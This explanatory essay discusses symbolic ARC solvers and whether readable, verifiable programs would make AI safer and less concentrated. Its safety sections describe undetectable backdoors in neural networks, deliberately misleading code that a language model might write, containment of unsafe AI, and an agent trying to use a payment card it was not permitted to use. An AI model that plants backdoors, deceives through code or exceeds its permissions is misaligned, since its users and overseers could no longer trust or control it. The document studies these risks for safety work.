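Several systems combine these parts and use a language model to write the programs. In the system by Zeng and colleagues, which reached about 99% on the public games, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes a program that describes how they change. AlexNot's pattern-matchers for finding objects handle part of the first step, but the games don't come with a list of objects, so the solver may have to revise its choice of objects as it plays.

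ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists others. All of these scores are for the public games, and the developers reported them themselves.

| System | How it works | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Tries to disprove its program of the game before planning with it | 100% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Checks each proposed rule against everything recorded so far before acting on it | 99.9% | $654 |
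| baseline1 | Writes and verifies a Python model of the game, then plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites and attacks the model | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents share and revise a model of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |

The first three results suggest that writing, checking and using explicit rules works very well. DreamTeam shows that a program of the game isn't enough by itself, although it dates from May, and the other results date from July, when developers had better language models. AlexNot would have to find such programs by mutation and matching alone. A program for a whole game is also likely to be much longer than a rule for one grid puzzle.

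### ARC-AGI-3 in December 2026

General-purpose models improved on these games even faster than on the grid puzzles. On the semi-private games the best score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Faisal reports the scores that ARC Prize released in December:

| System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider's adapter | 100% |
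| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Provider's adapter | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Standard | 81.2% |
| Tufa Labs | Offline competition | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Standard | 49.8% |

The setups differ mainly in what a model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it writes. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms, so Claude leads that comparison even though GPT-6.2 has the only perfect score.

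OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much memory matters. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the overall score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced about a sixth as much text. Without the two settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and it lost its oldest observations once the history passed 175,000 characters.

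A program inductor wouldn't have this problem, because its knowledge of the game consists of the recorded moves and the programs that explain them, and ordinary code can store both exactly. A similar idea won first place for papers in the 2026 competition. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

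Memory also affects the price. ARC Prize paid $26,098 to test GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting with the standard setup, and $17,332 with the adapter, which is about $315 for each of the 55 games. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so the remaining case for a symbolic player would be cost and readable rules rather than skill.

Tufa Labs' 72.56% is the most relevant score to compare a small solver with, because competition entries have to run offline. It is close to GPT-6.2's standard score, though the games were different. Tufa Labs' winning June entry, The Duck, used an open model with 27 billion weights that wrote and ran Python code while it played. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made The Duck worse, and that the gains came from better models and from letting them see the board as an image. The December winner may work differently,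 but these findings are a reason to doubt that hand-written pattern-matchers would help with games.

### From finding rules to inventing things

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than just known ones. Case and Danger, who wrote before any official material on the benchmark had appeared, call its subject open-ended innovation and sketch a design for this too.

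AlexNot scores a rule by how briefly it describes the examples, which doesn't work for an invention because there are no examples to describe. The program could instead score an invention by how much it helps solve other problems, which is how DreamCoder chooses operations for its library. Velocity would score well because it simplifies the equations of almost everything that moves. However, this method would favor only ideas that help with problems the program already has.

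Another possibility is to reward novelty. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that an evolutionary search can solve some mazes more reliably if it favours robots that end up somewhere new over robots that end up close to the exit. The route to the exit first leads away from it, so a search that rewards closeness can get stuck. But a maze has few places to go, while a program can be new and useless in endless ways, so a search for programs also needs an outside judgement of quality from people, experiments or a simulation.

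Case and Danger report one example of AlexNot inventing something, which they label "A Cherry-Picked Anecdote of Open-Ended Invention". Because they selected it from many results, it can show that such invention is possible but not how often it happens. To measure how often, they would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and have people judge all the results without knowing which program produced each one.

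## Whether readable programs would make AI safer and less concentrated

Case and Danger conclude from their grid-puzzle solver, AlexNot, that a larger symbolic part could make AI more plentiful and more secure, and could help keep a few organisations from holding all the power over it. They call AlexNot's reasoning "100% interpretable and verifiable", and the solver completes puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent on hardware that many people already own.

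### What readability adds to security

Nobody can read a large neural network in this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed, and right to be concerned, when they learn that developers don't understand how their own AI works. Similarly, Marcus felt less confident about what new risks GPT-6 Astra might bring because he lacked a clearer idea of what was "under the hood".

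A network's developer may also have built in a backdoor, a secret way of altering an input so that the network gives the answer the developer wants. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this is possible and that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test would find the backdoor in some kinds of network, even with full access to the weights. A person reading a three-step grid program would easily notice a step such as "if the corner cell is pink, return a blank grid".

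### Readable, verified and still wrong

A program is readable if a person can follow what it does. It is verified if someone has shown that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A readable, verified program can still do the wrong thing, because its specification may not describe what people want.

In an invented task with 10×10 grids and three examples, each input has several shapes on a black background, and each output has only one of them. A solver finds a program that keeps the largest shape and erases the rest. The program fits all three examples, and anyone can read it in a few seconds.

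The examples are a partial specification, and running the program shows that it meets them. A stronger specification would cover every possible grid, for instance "if the input has any shapes, the output has exactly one of them, in its original place". There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 10×10 grid, which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all.

The attempted proof fails here because the program keeps both shapes when two tie for largest, which a reader could easily overlook. The programmer adds a tie-break that keeps the tied shape that comes first when reading the grid line by line. Two shapes can't have the same first cell, so exactly one shape always remains, and the proof succeeds.

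The program still fails the test because the puzzle's author meant "keep the symmetrical shape". That shape happened to be the largest in all three examples but is the smallest in the test grid. The specification doesn't mention symmetry, so no proof based on it could have revealed the mistake.

Readability helps here more than the proof does. Someone who reads the rule "keep the largest" can go back to the examples, notice that the largest shape is also the only symmetrical one, and ask which property matters. A neural solver that predicts the grid directly produces no rule to question. But readability only helps if someone reads the program and has some idea of what the task's author wanted.

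### Long programs and unfamiliar authors

Verantyx, the symbolic ARC solver that an AI agent coded for kofdai, has 26,000 lines of Python. One person would need about 87 hours to read it at 300 lines an hour, a reasonable speed for careful review.

Its solutions to individual puzzles can be much shorter because they use ready-made operations. kofdai added one called "gravity_solver". The name suggests that things fall, but it doesn't show whether they stop at obstacles or whether a shape falls as a whole or cell by cell. A person has to read the code behind the name to find out, so AlexNot's programs are only as readable as their primitives.

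The problem gets worse if the computer builds its own library. DreamCoder's new operations have no meaningful names and build on each other, so a reader may have to work through several layers of definitions to understand one. In LILO, a 2023 system by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, a language model names and describes each new operation. This makes the library easier to use, but the model's descriptions can be plausible and still wrong.

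If a language model writes a program and ordinary code runs it, the program fully determines the answer. This is a clear advantage over the model's own account of its reasoning, which may leave out what actually led to its answer.

However, an author can write code to mislead its readers. Programmers used to do this for sport in the Underhanded C Contest, where they hid malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In 2015 the entrants wrote software that was supposed to check from radiation readings whether a nuclear warhead was genuine, but would secretly accept fakes. Programs found by evolutionary search may be confusing, but only by accident. A capable language model might deceive on purpose, and it can write code much faster than people can read it.

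### Machine-checked code

Formal verification reduces the need to read a program's code. A person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets its specification, and a small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof. The check works even if whoever wrote the code or the proof is dishonest.

Formal verification used to be extremely laborious. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed a proof for about 8,700 lines of code after roughly 20 person-years of work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, argues that AI coding agents could make it practical at scale. Verification can rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities, whereas a patch usually fixes one. The agenda acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk.

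AI agents have also begun to write the specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a system in which agents write them from existing software for a model checker to use. A model checker searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a rule, such as two computers acting as leader at the same time. The project grew out of a 2025 competition for using generative AI with TLA+, a specification language. Its developers conclude that a reliable method can be built from unreliable agents.

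Reliability is harder to achieve when the starting point is a sentence in English. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations into formal language are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. Suppose a shop's rule is "only managers may approve refunds over $500", and the translation is "if a manager approves a refund, it is over $500". The translation is well-formed, but it forbids managers from approving small refunds and lets a clerk approve one of $10,000. A proof that the software obeys it would give the shop false assurance, which is the danger the survey warns about.

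People don't always notice such mistakes either. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study with practitioners, one participant said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". Participants suggested comparing a specification with existing documentation or trying it on concrete cases. In the shop, one test with a clerk and a $10,000 refund would expose the error.

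### Guarantees from explicit world models

Proofs about software alone can't show how it will affect the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. AlexNot is relevant mainly to the world model, since Case and Danger argue that symbolic reasoning can help AI find "robust causal world models".

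A water tank shows how this works. The tank holds 100 litres, and its pump adds at most 10 litres a minute. Once a minute, a controller checks the level and runs the pump for the next minute only if the tank holds less than 90 litres. The level therefore stays below 100 litres, so the tank never overflows.

That proof depends on the pump adding no more than 10 litres. If it adds 12, a tank with 89 litres will overflow. A cautious engineer could assume the pump adds up to 15 litres and have the controller stop at 85. The guarantee would then allow for a larger error in the model, but the tank would hold less water. The specification also has a gap, since a controller that never ran the pump would satisfy it.

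Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* describes plans for a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. The world models are meant to "soundly over approximate" the systems they describe, as the engineer's 15 litres does for the pump. The programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, and is funding work on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because code defines much of what a computer system can do, while nobody has a complete set of rules for a hospital.

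Verification can also be used to contain unsafe AI. Web Directions' *Alignment with Awakening*, a summary of a podcast with Dalrymple, compares unsafe AI to uranium inside an engineered vessel. The AI could not escape, and people would take out only results they could prove safe. That could work for a computer chip design with a precise specification but would be much less useful for advice on foreign policy.

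### The case against fixed specifications

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the difficulty is structural, so better engineering can't fully remove it. Any fixed specification of human values will eventually meet situations it doesn't fit, and capable AI systems will create some of those situations. The paper acknowledges that current methods make AI more helpful and less harmful, but describes them as safety measures for tools, not a solution for autonomous systems.

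It cites a result by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that, when a requirement must hold forever, a tiny change in the probabilities can completely change which behaviour is best. Suppose a delivery robot must never fall into a canal, and its world model lists the shortest route's risk as zero. If the true risk is one in a million per trip, the robot will probably be fine for years. But it has a 63% chance of falling in over a million trips, and it is certain to fall in over an unlimited number. A longer route with no risk would then be the only acceptable one.

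The paper also cites a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Short programs and water tanks can still be easy to verify. The objection about changing circumstances is more serious for Dalrymple's approach. *The Specification Trap* recommends keeping specifications open to revision, but a proof covers only the version it was written for, so every revision could require a new proof.

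A less ambitious approach is to check each action just before an AI agent takes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this the most mature method in its survey and the only one with demonstrated use in real products, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that handled transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. An agent might cancel a customer's flight as instructed, then try to pay for the new one with a card it has no permission to use. Blocking the payment would be right, but it would leave the customer without a flight.

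ARC puzzles avoid most of these difficulties. Nothing outside the grids affects the answer, the examples contain no errors, and each test has an exact answer. AlexNot's readable programs are therefore good evidence for verifiable AI in areas with similarly clear rules, but weak evidence for it elsewhere.

### Peer-to-peer AGI

Case and Danger's ideas for future research include a proposal for spreading the benefits, under the heading "P2P AGI: a win-win-win for us all?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In a peer-to-peer (P2P) network, the participants' computers connect directly to each other, as in file sharing, so no company has to run a central server. The three wins are presumably abundance, security and a wider distribution of power.

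P2P Foundation's *P2P AGI* used the name before the proposal did, for a decentralised collective intelligence "vastly smarter than humans". It calls the prospect of one organisation controlling AGI dystopian.

Program search would suit such a network. Different computers can evolve separate populations and occasionally exchange their best programs, a standard technique that also helps preserve diversity. A program with 46 symbols, at 7 bits each, takes up only about 40 bytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for NVARC's four billion weights at two bytes each. The recipient can also check the sender's claim that a program fits the examples by running it, which takes a fraction of a second.

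Running a stranger's program can be dangerous. A language that can only transform grids is fairly safe, since the worst a program can do is waste time or return a wrong grid. A program in a general-purpose language such as Python could delete files or steal passwords. The network would need more powerful languages to do more useful work, and those languages would require stronger protections.

### Who gains from cheap AI

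AI systems have mostly been getting larger. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that the few organisations able to afford them may capture all the economic value, and that concentration of power could be the "default path". AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* observes that the main companies have hardly changed in two years, and that even the newer ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are backed by Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

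Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of private companies shouldn't decide who can work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded research commons so that outside researchers can compete with those companies. With a cheap method, the commons could do much more research on the same budget, and AlexNot's developers have already given up their copyright.

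Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has also written that "extreme concentration of power" is not the safe path for AI. On Techdirt's *decentralization* page, Mike Masnick agrees but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust with delivering the alternative.

Low cost alone may not change who is ahead, because a large company can also run AlexNot, and on far more processor cores than an individual can. If extra computing raises the score, the company will get better results than someone with a laptop. If it doesn't, both will get the same results, but they will fall behind the large neural models. The low price would spread power most in areas where a small program is good enough, such as routine data conversion.

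Cheap local AI also makes misuse harder to prevent. Konwinski accepts that more capable AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore seem reasonable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can do none of this once the program is on someone else's computer. Readable code may make the problem worse, because users could find the safety checks and delete them.

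This concern applies to much more capable successors, not to a grid-puzzle solver. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger imagines everyone waking up a thousand times smarter. Many people would probably start exploiting flaws in society's rules that they aren't clever enough to exploit now, and the result might resemble anarchy. If only one person did, power would become extremely concentrated, and Krueger doesn't regard either outcome as a solution.

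Ben Goertzel, who founded the decentralised AI company SingularityNET, comes closest to Case and Danger's position. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* argues that open, decentralised AI with both neural and symbolic parts is the safest route. But someone could take part of such a network and build a harmful system, so *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes using cryptography to make the network hard to fork, meaning to copy and then develop separately. This restriction conflicts with AlexNot's licence, which lets anyone fork the code.

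Alex Chalmers proposes a political remedy instead. According to Belshaw's summary in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Chalmers holds that decentralisation works only within a framework that sets boundaries and can step in when things go wrong. For a peer-to-peer network, this might be a body that warns participants about a harmful program and asks them to stop sharing it. The more power this body had to enforce its requests, the more it would resemble the central authority the network was meant to avoid.
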